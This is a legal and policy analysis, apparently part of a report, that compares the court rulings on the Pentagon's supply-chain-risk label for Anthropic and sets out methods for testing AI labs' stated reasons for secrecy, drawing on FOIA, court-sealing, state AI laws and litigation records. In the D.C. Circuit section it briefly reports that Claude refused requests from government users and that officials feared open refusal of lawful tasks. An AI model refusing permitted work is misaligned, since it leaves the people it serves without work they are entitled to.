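This conduct is strong evidence that officials did not believe Anthropic would sabotage its model, but much weaker evidence that they were punishing speech. The government argued that a department angry about public criticism would have stopped negotiating. Lin answered that officials may have wanted to punish Anthropic in public and then quietly make a deal. The conduct also fits a simpler explanation, that the Department wanted Claude without the two restrictions and used threats to get it.

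Finally, the measures reached far beyond the stated risk. Hegseth could have protected military systems by no longer buying Claude for them. But Trump's order covered agencies with no national security role, and Hegseth's barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban and did not defend it. Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to determine that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth signed a statement using those words, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered an alternative.

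Some conservatives joined Anthropic's allies in praising the ruling. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) criticised officials for making flimsy security allegations against businesses and attacking them on social media.

### Whether the government would have acted anyway

Lin applied a version of the same-decision test. Following an earlier decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, she required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had not spoken out, not merely that it could have. The distinction matters because powerful organisations can usually find a reason that would have justified their decision. For example, the Department was free to stop buying Claude over the contract terms alone, but that does not show that it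 would have banned every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that officials had acted only after the company refused to lift its restrictions.

Lin gave two answers. First, Anthropic had imposed the restrictions for two years. During that time the Department gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Nobody in government recorded a concern about its trustworthiness until the dispute became public. Second, the government said in a court filing that it feared secret changes to the model, whatever contractual rights it had. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms, so its refusal alone could not explain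 the punishment.

The first answer is persuasive, but the second gives too much weight to an argument lawyers wrote months later. On 24 February, before Amodei publicly refused, Hegseth had told him that accepting the terms would avert the designation. That ultimatum also weakens the inference from timing. Lin stressed that the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement, but Hegseth's deadline also expired on the day of the punishment. Anthropic refused and went public at the same time, and no other company had refused the same terms in private, so nobody could check how the Department would treat a company that objected privately.

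Lin also had to address *AFGE v. Trump* (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit had recently rejected a federal employee union's similar retaliation claim. In that case, officials had made hostile remarks in talking points accompanying an executive order. The order itself contained no such language and had a legitimate national security basis, so the appeals court found that the government would have issued it anyway. In Anthropic's case, Lin wrote, the hostile language was in the challenged orders themselves, and the government had no legitimate security reason for such sweeping bans. The lack of a legitimate reason is the more useful difference for other cases, because officials and companies can learn to keep hostile language out of formal documents.

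### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Department's view that using Claude posed a security risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas had left the Department unsure that the model would work when needed.

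The majority did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile, because the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to interfere with its use. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report from the small news site Bot Mutiny that quotes the opinion at length, the judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it has no "kill switch". The judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

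They also rejected the retaliation claim. They accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the Act lists "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read the word as covering only deliberate subversion and deception. She thought Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

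Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's temporary March order, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the designation under the 2018 Act stands and the one under section 3252 does not.

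### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the two laws explains most of the disagreement over whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk. Section 3252 requires a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system, so Lin had to ask whether the Department had grounds to suspect covert hostility. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that narrower definition. But Henderson read the broader law much as Lin had read the narrower one, so the wording did not settle the matter by itself. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors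 uncertain about what counts as a risk.

The broader definition also changed what the evidence proved. Lin tested the claim that Anthropic might secretly sabotage Claude, and the threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude contradicts that claim. The majority accepted a different claim, that Claude might openly refuse a lawful military task. A department worried about refusals might well threaten to compel supply without restrictions and keep negotiating to remove them. An outsider therefore has to establish exactly which fear the organisation has stated before treating its conduct as proof of pretext.

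The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which were the broadest measures and used the most hostile language. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Department's own supply chain, which is easier to explain by a contract dispute. The judges defined the speech differently too. Lin asked whether officials had punished Anthropic for airing the dispute in public. In summarising its decision, the D.C. Circuit majority said that officials had not punished the company for supporting regulation of AI. Officials could have punished Anthropic for airing the dispute but not for supporting regulation.

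Differences in the record explain less, because many of the facts were the same and the judges weighed them differently. Lin noted, for instance, that when Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation consisted of an executive's question to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The D.C. Circuit majority treated similar incidents as grounds for real uncertainty. That court did have one important additional fact, which was that the Department had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's response and refused on 3 June to change its decision. The majority held that any failure to give earlier notice had therefore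 done no harm.

Deference explains much of the remaining difference between the two rulings, most clearly on narrower measures. Both laws require the Secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin looked for evidence that someone had considered such measures and found none. The majority accepted that Hegseth had preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude. A court conducting a searching review examines what the officials did and believed, rather than deferring to any result a reasonable official could have reached.

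The D.C. Circuit had signalled its approach in April, when it declined to suspend the designation during the case. According to Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. But the same court does not always defer to the government. Nine days before Lin's ruling, it held that the government should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company, and Lin relied on that decision.

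Thayer (2026), whose America First Policy Institute backed the government, argues for more deference in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a vital system. The argument has some force, since a commander cannot wait for a court to find out whether a model will refuse an order.

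The security rationale is weaker when the uncertainty comes only from the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas called it "still unpredictable". Both descriptions are fair, but they apply to every advanced AI model, including those the Department would buy instead. Lin therefore asked what set Anthropic apart from other suppliers, and found only its questions and its public refusal.

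A lab makes a similar argument from uncertainty when it says it cannot rule out harm from publishing a model's reasoning traces. That argument would nearly always succeed under the D.C. Circuit's approach, because hardly anyone can rule out harm from a system that nobody fully understands. But a private company is no more entitled to that deference than to the presumption of regularity. Lin's approach is better suited to testing a lab's claim, though Lin relied on internal emails and sworn statements that outsiders seldom have.

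## Stating a secrecy claim so that it can be tested

The two courts in the Anthropic cases disagreed partly because one examined a fear of secret sabotage and the other examined a fear of open refusal. Labs' reasons for secrecy are often vaguer than either of these. If a lab says only that it withholds something "for safety", it can name another danger whenever a critic rules one out. An outsider therefore has to start by stating the claim in enough detail that evidence could prove it wrong.

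### The six fields

Six details make most secrecy claims testable. The table lists them for an invented lab that will not publish the list of phrases its biology filter blocks.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| The item | The list of blocked phrases |
| The harm | Someone obtains instructions for growing a dangerous virus |
| Who would cause it | A person with basic laboratory training and no expert help |
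| How disclosure helps them | They could reword their questions to avoid the listed phrases |
| To whom the lab denies the item | The public and customers, but not government testers |
| Until when | Until the lab replaces the list with another kind of filter |

Any of these entries could turn out to be false. The list may have been on a hackers' forum for months, in which case publishing it would help nobody. The lab may have turned away government testers too, although its reason for secrecy applies only to the public. Or it may have replaced the filter last year and still be hiding the old list.

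The audience and the time limit often matter most, though they are easy to overlook. A danger that justifies keeping something from the public may not justify keeping it from an auditor, and many dangers are temporary. A lab has little safety reason to leave these two fields blank, since neither answer helps an attacker. It needs to take more care when explaining how disclosure would help an attacker, but the entry in the table does this without revealing a single phrase.

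An outsider should fill in the form from the lab's own statements, note the date of each, and ask the lab about any blanks. If the lab does not answer, the outsider can enter the most plausible answer but should mark it as a guess. Otherwise the outsider may refute a claim the lab never made. A blank does not show that the lab's reason is false, because press offices write short statements for many reasons.

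### Lists of withheld documents

Much of the form for a testable secrecy claim comes from lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from US federal agencies but not from private companies. An agency can refuse a request under nine exemptions, such as those for classified information and personal privacy, but it has to prove that an exemption applies.

Agencies used to justify withholding documents with a general statement from an official, which left the requester arguing about documents that only the agency had read. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), law professor Robert Vaughn wanted government reports on how agencies managed their staff. The D.C. Circuit required the government to list what it was withholding, part by part, and to give an exemption and a reason for each part. Lawyers call such a list a Vaughn index. An agency may group similar documents,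 but it cannot withhold a whole file because it has a good reason to withhold one paragraph.

Since Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act in 2016, an agency that withholds a record under an exemption must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects. The D.C. Circuit's *Jason Leopold v. DOJ* confirms that this requirement applies to every exemption except the one for records that other laws make secret.

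In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the same court, the D.C. Circuit, explained what an agency has to show. In 2007 an FBI agent investigating bomb threats at a school had posed as an Associated Press journalist and sent the anonymous suspect a link to a fake article. Clicking the link installed software that revealed the computer's location. After the trick became public in 2014, the Associated Press and the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group, asked for the records. The FBI withheld some of them under an exemption that lets officials discuss policy candidly before they settle it.

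To show harm, the FBI relied mainly on two paragraphs covering all of these documents, in which an official predicted that staff would be less candid if their opinions might become public. The judges called this boilerplate and pointed out that the same official had used nearly identical wording in an unrelated case in 2008. They required the FBI to explain how releasing each type of material "would", not "could", impede its discussions, and they did not count fear of embarrassment as harm. The panel included Judge Katsas, who later deferred to the government in the Anthropic case.

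One of the FBI's reasons for secrecy did not fit the document. FBI staff had used a simple form to correct factual errors in a draft report by the Justice Department's inspector general. The FBI said that releasing the form would expose "unrefined opinions", but the form had room only for the location of each error, the disputed fact and the correction. Outsiders can test a lab's reason in the same way, by checking whether the item contains what the lab says is dangerous. They can also check whether the lab's sentence would make just as much sense if it were about something else.

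The judges did let the FBI withhold emails about whether to change its undercover tactics. The FBI described the harm no more specifically for these emails, but the context made the danger clear. A lab deserves the same leeway when the danger is obvious, as it may be for the weights of a model that is very good at hacking.

A refusal that has failed can also succeed later with a better explanation. When the case returned to the trial court, the government gave more specific reasons for withholding drafts of the inspector general's report. The Department of Justice's *Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2022), a summary of the later ruling, reports that these reasons, including a prediction that future reports would be less accurate, met the test. But a specific reason can still be untrue, and anyone who gets a second chance can write one to fit the test. An outsider who persuades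 a lab to fill in the form should therefore keep the lab's original answer.

The Act also gives an example of a time limit. Its exemption for policy discussions does not cover records that were at least 25 years old when someone requested them. A sensible limit for an AI lab would be much shorter, since an AI model can be outdated within a year.

### Sealed court files

A lab that goes to court may have to give specific reasons for secrecy. American courts presume that the public may read what the parties file, so a company that wants to seal a document must justify sealing it.

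The leading case in California, where several of the largest labs are based, is *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006). A newspaper sought documents from a police detective's lawsuit against the city, and the federal government objected to releasing some of them. The Ninth Circuit held that anyone who wants to seal documents attached to a motion that could decide a case must give "compelling reasons" supported by specific facts. A trade secret can be a compelling reason, but embarrassment or the risk of further lawsuits is not enough by itself. The court found the government's supporting statements insufficient because they described harms, including danger to informants, in general terms without linking them to particular documents.

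A weaker standard, "good cause", applies to papers that have little to do with the merits of a case. But the federal trial court in San Francisco also requires a party to explain what injury disclosure would cause and why a step less restrictive than sealing would not prevent it. These explanations are often public even when the documents are not. A journalist who gets a vague answer about training data from a lab may therefore find a more precise one, given under oath, in a copyright case.

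### Redactions under AI laws

California and New York require some developers to publish safety documents and to give reasons for what they black out. Neither state requires them to publish weights or reasoning traces.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the results. Developers may redact what is "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting, and keep the original text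 for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) contains almost the same redaction clause.

The character of a redaction corresponds to the item in the form, and its justification should include the harm. Neither law requires a developer to name who would cause the harm, how disclosure would help them, who else may read the text or when the danger will end. A developer might also cite several grounds for one redaction, such as "trade secrets and public safety", so an outsider should ask which ground applies to which passage. Because trade secrets are a lawful ground, a developer has no legal need to present a commercial redaction as a safety measure, though it may still prefer to because safety sounds better.

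SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can also avoid giving a reason for secrecy by leaving an awkward detail out of the summary instead of redacting it. Comparing the summary with earlier ones, or with an outside tester's account of the same model, may reveal the omission.

Both laws penalise false statements, which could include a false reason for a redaction. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Sincerity alone is therefore no defence, which makes the rule closer to the stricter version of the honest-belief rule in employment law. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later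 one. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, so an outsider who doubts a redaction can complain but cannot take the developer to court under either law.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model, redacting only what national security laws require, and keep detailed records on the model for at least ten years. The public gets a summary at most, and developers may remove material from it that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code's rule on these summaries does not require developers to explain the removals.

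A European official can therefore read material that is withheld from the public. A Californian reader gets a reason for each redaction but has no assurance that any official has checked that reason against the original text. The European arrangement shows why the form has a field for the audience. A lab that gives the AI Office its full test results cannot say that they are too dangerous for any outsider to see, although it can still object to publishing them.

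### Who checks the reasons

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) criticised the drafts of these state laws because they didn't require anyone to check whether a redaction was justified. A trade secret can be almost any information that a company keeps secret and that is valuable because competitors lack it, such as a test method, a failed experiment or even the fact that a lab is working on a particular ability. Developers could therefore arguably redact a great deal, and the law would in effect presume their claims valid if there were no way to contest them.

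Even a genuine trade secret can be something the public needs to know. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and very efficient safety test, which a competitor could copy after learning its basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole method, and readers would then be unable to judge whether the test was any good.

Hattingh proposed two changes. One would bar developers from redacting trade secrets that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how developers manage them. The other would require developers to send their redactions and reasons to the state attorney general, who could challenge the redactions after hearing the developer's side. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already allow similar challenges, and members of the public can petition for one.

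The two changes would work best together. If developers could no longer redact important risk information as a trade secret, they would have more reason to claim that disclosing it would threaten public safety. Someone would then need to read the unredacted version to check whether the safety reason was real.

California and New York adopted neither change, and New York even removed a provision that would have made checking easier. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the version signed in December 2025 required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to state officials. The 2026 amendment that replaced it does not. The amendment does let a new state office write rules about sending frameworks to the office, so officials could restore some of this access without another law.

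Illinois's July 2026 law went further in one respect, as the first to require a yearly outside audit of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But the developer redacts the audit report before sending it to the state (DLA Piper, 2026). Hattingh had doubted that auditors chosen by developers would have the interest or expertise to settle disputes over trade secrets.

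These gaps fit poorly with the advice California received from Bommasani and colleagues, who pointed to other industries where independent checks on companies' safety claims proved useful. An attorney general who suspects an unjustified redaction can still sue, since unnecessary redactions arguably break the law and the five-year rule should mean that the original still exists. The threat of a suit is a real deterrent, but it depends on someone noticing a problem in text they cannot read. Having a neutral reader inspect the original privately would avoid this difficulty.

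### When disclosure takes property

The US Constitution limits a state's power to force companies to publish trade secrets. Trade secrets can count as property, and the government must pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. Publishing a secret can destroy its value, so a disclosure law may amount to a taking.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency and that a later law let the agency disclose. Hattingh explains that the result depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Disclosure could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data while the government was promising confidentiality, but not if it had done so after the new law removed that promise. Even for the older data, the Supreme Court did not block disclosure, because Monsanto could seek compensation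 afterwards.

Some courts have protected companies that never received a promise of secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products when doing so could reduce health risks. The court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy because the law had traditionally let tobacco companies withhold their ingredients. Hattingh worries that AI laws with broad trade secret exemptions will create the same expectation and make it harder to require more disclosure later.

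This limit applies to compulsory disclosure and does not support a claim that disclosure is dangerous. It can even help an outsider investigate motive, since a lab that claims a trade secret asserts that the information is valuable because its rivals do not have it. If the same lab tells the public that it withholds the information for safety, the outsider can cite the trade secret claim as the lab's own statement of a commercial motive. The safety reason may still be true, but the lab's public statement omits the commercial one.

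### OpenAI's refusal to describe GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out most of the facts about how the company had built the model. The report gave its reason in half a sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". The table breaks that refusal into the six fields. Its last column gives an invented example of a testable claim about one of the omitted items.

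| Field | OpenAI's statement | An invented testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| The item | Architecture (including model size), hardware, computing power, dataset construction, training method "or similar" | The method for choosing chemistry texts for the training data |
| The harm | Blank, apart from "safety implications" | Another model gives detailed help with making nerve agents |
| Who would cause it | Blank | A group that can afford to train a model but lacks experience in choosing data |
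| How disclosure helps them | Blank | It saves them months of trial and error |
| To whom the lab denies the item | The public; OpenAI planned to share more details with some third parties | The public, but not government testers |
| Until when | Blank | Until another developer publishes a similar method |

Four fields stay blank. The item field is filled in, but it combines several things that need separate reasons. A detailed training method might help someone build a dangerous model, but it is much harder to see how a criminal would use the number of weights in GPT-4. A Vaughn index would have required OpenAI to give a separate reason for withholding each one.

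The context also doesn't show which harm OpenAI feared, though it did for the FBI's emails. OpenAI may have feared that malicious groups would use the details to build their own model, or that other labs would use them to move faster and take less care. An outsider would test the first fear by looking at who could afford to train such a model in 2023, and the second by looking at how much the details would have sped up OpenAI's rivals. In the second case, the safety reason would be almost impossible to separate from the competitive one.

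OpenAI openly named competition as a reason, so it cannot be accused of hiding that motive. But its statement does not show whether safety alone would have been enough reason to withhold any particular item. An outsider could start with the simplest item on the list, the model's size, and ask OpenAI what harm it thought disclosing it would cause.

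## Collecting the record of how the decision was made

OpenAI wrote its half-sentence about GPT-4 for publication. To learn whether the company left information out for safety or competitive reasons, an outsider would want to read what its staff wrote to each other before the release. Courts also prefer this kind of evidence, called a contemporaneous record, because it was written while people were making the decision and before anyone challenged it.

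In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), the English judge George Leggatt advised judges in commercial cases to rely on documents and known facts, and to put little weight on what witnesses recall of meetings. He explained that people alter a memory each time they recall it, and that a witness who has spent months preparing for trial with one side's lawyers tends to remember what helps that side.

### Reasons that come too late

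*SEC v. Chenery* (1943) established that an American government agency cannot defend a decision with after-the-fact reasons. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The SEC relied on earlier court rulings about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support its decision. The government's lawyers also pointed to the SEC's experience with reorganisations, which the Court would not consider because the SEC had not relied on it when making the decision. The SEC later reached the same result on the basis of that experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

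*DHS v. Regents* (2020) applied the rule to a head of department. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Acting Secretary Elaine Duke said she was ending it because the Attorney General considered it unlawful. Nine months later, after a judge asked for a fuller explanation, Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, added several policy reasons. Five justices refused to consider the added reasons because Nielsen was defending Duke's decision, not making a new one. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that late reasons make critics and courts "chase a moving target".

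Justice Kavanaugh disagreed. He would have applied the rule only to reasons that lawyers think up during a lawsuit, not to those given by Nielsen, the official in charge. He saw little point in making her reissue the same memo under another name.

The rule does not bind private companies, and an after-the-fact reason can be true. Suppose a lab withholds a model's training details in March, and a test in September shows that they would help someone build a weapon. That result is a good reason to keep the details secret from then on, but it cannot be why the lab withheld them in March.

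### Private papers that contradicted the public reason

Lawyers in American criminal trials may reject some potential jurors without explanation, but not because of their race. At the 1987 trial of Timothy Foster, a Black teenager accused of murdering an elderly white woman in Georgia, prosecutors rejected all four remaining Black candidates. They gave the judge reasons other than race for each rejection, and the courts accepted those reasons for years.

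In 2006 Foster obtained the prosecution's file under Georgia's public records law. Someone had highlighted the Black candidates' names in green, and a list headed "definite NO's" began with five of them. The lead prosecutor had told the judge that one candidate, Marilyn Garrett, was a close call whom he rejected at the last minute, but her name was on that list. He had also said he rejected Eddie Hood partly because Hood's church opposed the death penalty, but a note in the file recorded that the church left the question to its members.

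The Supreme Court ruled 7–1 for Foster in *Foster v. Chatman* (2016). The state objected that nobody knew who had written many of the notes. Chief Justice Roberts answered that they came from the prosecution's own file, and relied most on where they contradicted what the prosecutor had told the judge. The state also suggested that prosecutors had tracked race only to prepare for an accusation of bias. Roberts wrote that this argument "reeks of afterthought", since the state had not offered it in almost 30 years.

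In *Epic v. Apple*, Apple had to hand over its papers during the dispute. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to payment pages outside its App Store, where Apple usually took 30%. In January 2024 Apple began to allow this, but charged 27% on those outside purchases. Its witnesses said the fee reflected a consultant's study of what Apple's services were worth, and a finance executive testified that Apple had not settled on a fee until that month.

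Gonzalez Rogers then ordered Apple to produce its internal documents. She found that Apple had chosen the main features of the plan in July 2023, months before the study, and that its staff knew a three-point discount would leave most developers no better off. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, she also referred the company and the executive to federal prosecutors over possible perjury.

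Apple had withheld more than a third of the documents by claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers seeking legal advice from them. When the court questioned these claims, Apple dropped about two fifths of them. Judge Gonzalez Rogers punished the overuse of privilege as a separate contempt. Federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, protect a document with both legal and business purposes only if the legal purpose is the main one, so copying a lawyer on a pricing plan does not make it privileged.

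The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 (*Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, 2025). The judges accepted that Apple had acted in bad faith and that Gonzalez Rogers had properly used the documents Apple called privileged. They also told her to reconsider what commission Apple may charge, as *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports. Apple (2026) asked the Supreme Court in May to review the case, arguing that a court can find contempt only if its order clearly prohibited the exact conduct in question.

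An outsider can ask any lab that cites a risk assessment when it made its decision and when it finished the assessment, the same question that exposed Apple. A lab can give both dates without revealing anything dangerous. Claiming that its deliberations are privileged doesn't prove the lab did anything wrong, because honest companies also consult lawyers. But privilege covers what people told their lawyers, not the underlying facts, such as the date of a test.

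### What an outsider can obtain

The table ranks the main records by how much a lab risks by making a false statement in them. System cards are reports that labs publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards.

| Record | Risk of a false statement | Where to get it | What it tends to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony and trial exhibits | Prosecution for perjury, or contempt of court | PACER, the federal courts' paid database, or the free archive CourtListener | Who decided, when, and what they told each other |
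| Securities filings | Lawsuits by investors and penalties from the SEC | EDGAR, the SEC's free database | What the company's secrets are worth to it |
| Filings under AI laws | In California, up to $1 million per violation | The developer's website | Which risks the lab assessed, and its reasons for redactions |
| System cards | Bad publicity, unless the card also serves as a legal filing | The lab's website, with old versions in the Internet Archive | What the lab tested |
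| Interviews and posts | Embarrassment | News sites, podcasts and social media | How executives explain a decision when nobody has edited the answer |

Sworn testimony needs careful reading because the Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness meant it to mislead. An executive who testifies that "we discussed misuse at length" has not sworn that misuse was the reason for the decision. Internal emails are unsworn, but they are valuable because the writers were trying to get something done and usually did not expect outsiders to read them.

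Few people look at the drafts and letters behind securities filings. Companies often send the SEC confidential drafts of a prospectus, the document that describes a share offering, and must publish these drafts at least 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors. After the review ends, the SEC also publishes its staff's questions and the company's replies. If a company softened a sentence about its trade secrets between drafts, the letters may show why.

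AI developers must report serious safety incidents to California's emergency services office, but the state's public records law does not cover those reports. The law does cover much of the other correspondence between companies and state bodies, including public universities. Outsiders can request this correspondence much as Foster did, although agencies may withhold trade secrets.

Interviews rank last because speakers risk little by answering falsely, but an answer that hurts the speaker's own side deserves more weight. The day after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding the details. Sutskever had no obvious motive to invent that. The interview helps answer the question the technical report left open, at least for one senior person and for the omitted details as a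 group.

### OpenAI's early emails about openness

*Musk v. OpenAI* produced an unusually good record of how a lab's founders thought about secrecy. Elon Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose for profit.

Musk's lawyers filed OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, in which the founders promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The last two words gave OpenAI wide discretion, and the founders privately discussed how they might use it. In January 2016 Musk sent colleagues an article arguing that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps whoever is least careful. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything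 was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, in response to Musk's first lawsuit.

The email supports OpenAI's safety reason, because Sutskever was worrying about unsafe AI years before the company had a product to protect. It also shows that OpenAI's early openness had a practical motive that its public announcements did not mention. Sutskever already expected OpenAI to become less open seven years before the 2023 interview, in which he said that it had been "wrong" to share its research so openly. The interview alone would suggest that he had changed his mind. The email cannot show why OpenAI withheld a particular fact about GPT-4, since a general plan to share less fits both a safety motive and a commercial one.

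The trial did not settle what the exhibits prove. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Neither side can therefore cite the outcome as proof of OpenAI's motives, but the exhibits are still useful to outsiders.

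### What Anthropic tells investors and the public

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic has explained in both the filing and its public posts why it tries to stop rivals from copying its models, so outsiders can compare the two explanations.

Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* mostly gives a safety reason, that copied models lose the original's safeguards. But *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by the investment firm Variant, quotes another passage from the post, where Anthropic says competitors can acquire powerful abilities "in a fraction of the time" and at a fraction of the cost.

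According to Zhou's (2026) paraphrase in *The China Clause*, Anthropic told investors that copying could make its products less distinctive and help competitors launch cheaper ones. It also told them that copying could reproduce Claude's abilities without the safety controls and raise national security concerns. Anthropic therefore gave both audiences both kinds of reason, so a critic could not fairly accuse it of hiding the commercial one. The emphasis differs, but that is weak evidence of motive, since a prospectus has to describe threats to the business.

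A figure from an investor meeting is more informative. Anthropic told investors in October that distillation had accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. The company said it had cut this back "materially" in the third quarter. Willison calculates that 5% of the second quarter's revenue would be over half a billion dollars. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, so the figure is less reliable than one in the filing.

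Giving up that much revenue suggests that Anthropic took copying seriously, but a company that feared only its rivals might do the same. Dates would help separate the two motives by showing how long Anthropic kept selling to any customer it had identified as a national security threat, and whether it acted as quickly against copiers too weak to compete with it.

In a video for the offering, Anthropic also tells investors about the value of its "compute multipliers", discoveries that reduce the computing power needed for training. With a fourfold multiplier, a lab needs only 25 units of computing power to train a model that used to need 100. Anthropic says these discoveries give it an advantage "that's hard to replicate". Publishing them would presumably make that advantage easier to replicate. Like a trade secret claim, the video is the company's own statement of a commercial motive. Anthropic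 has not hidden that motive, though. Amodei said publicly in March 2025 that some of these secrets were worth $100 million and took only a few lines of code.

The comparison is less helpful for weights. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reports that Amodei's public reason for caution is the risk of misuse. Critics quoted by The Next Web think Anthropic dislikes open weights because they compete with its business. Zhou reports that the filing describes weights as prime targets for state-sponsored theft. This fits either view, because state-sponsored thieves tend to steal what is valuable.

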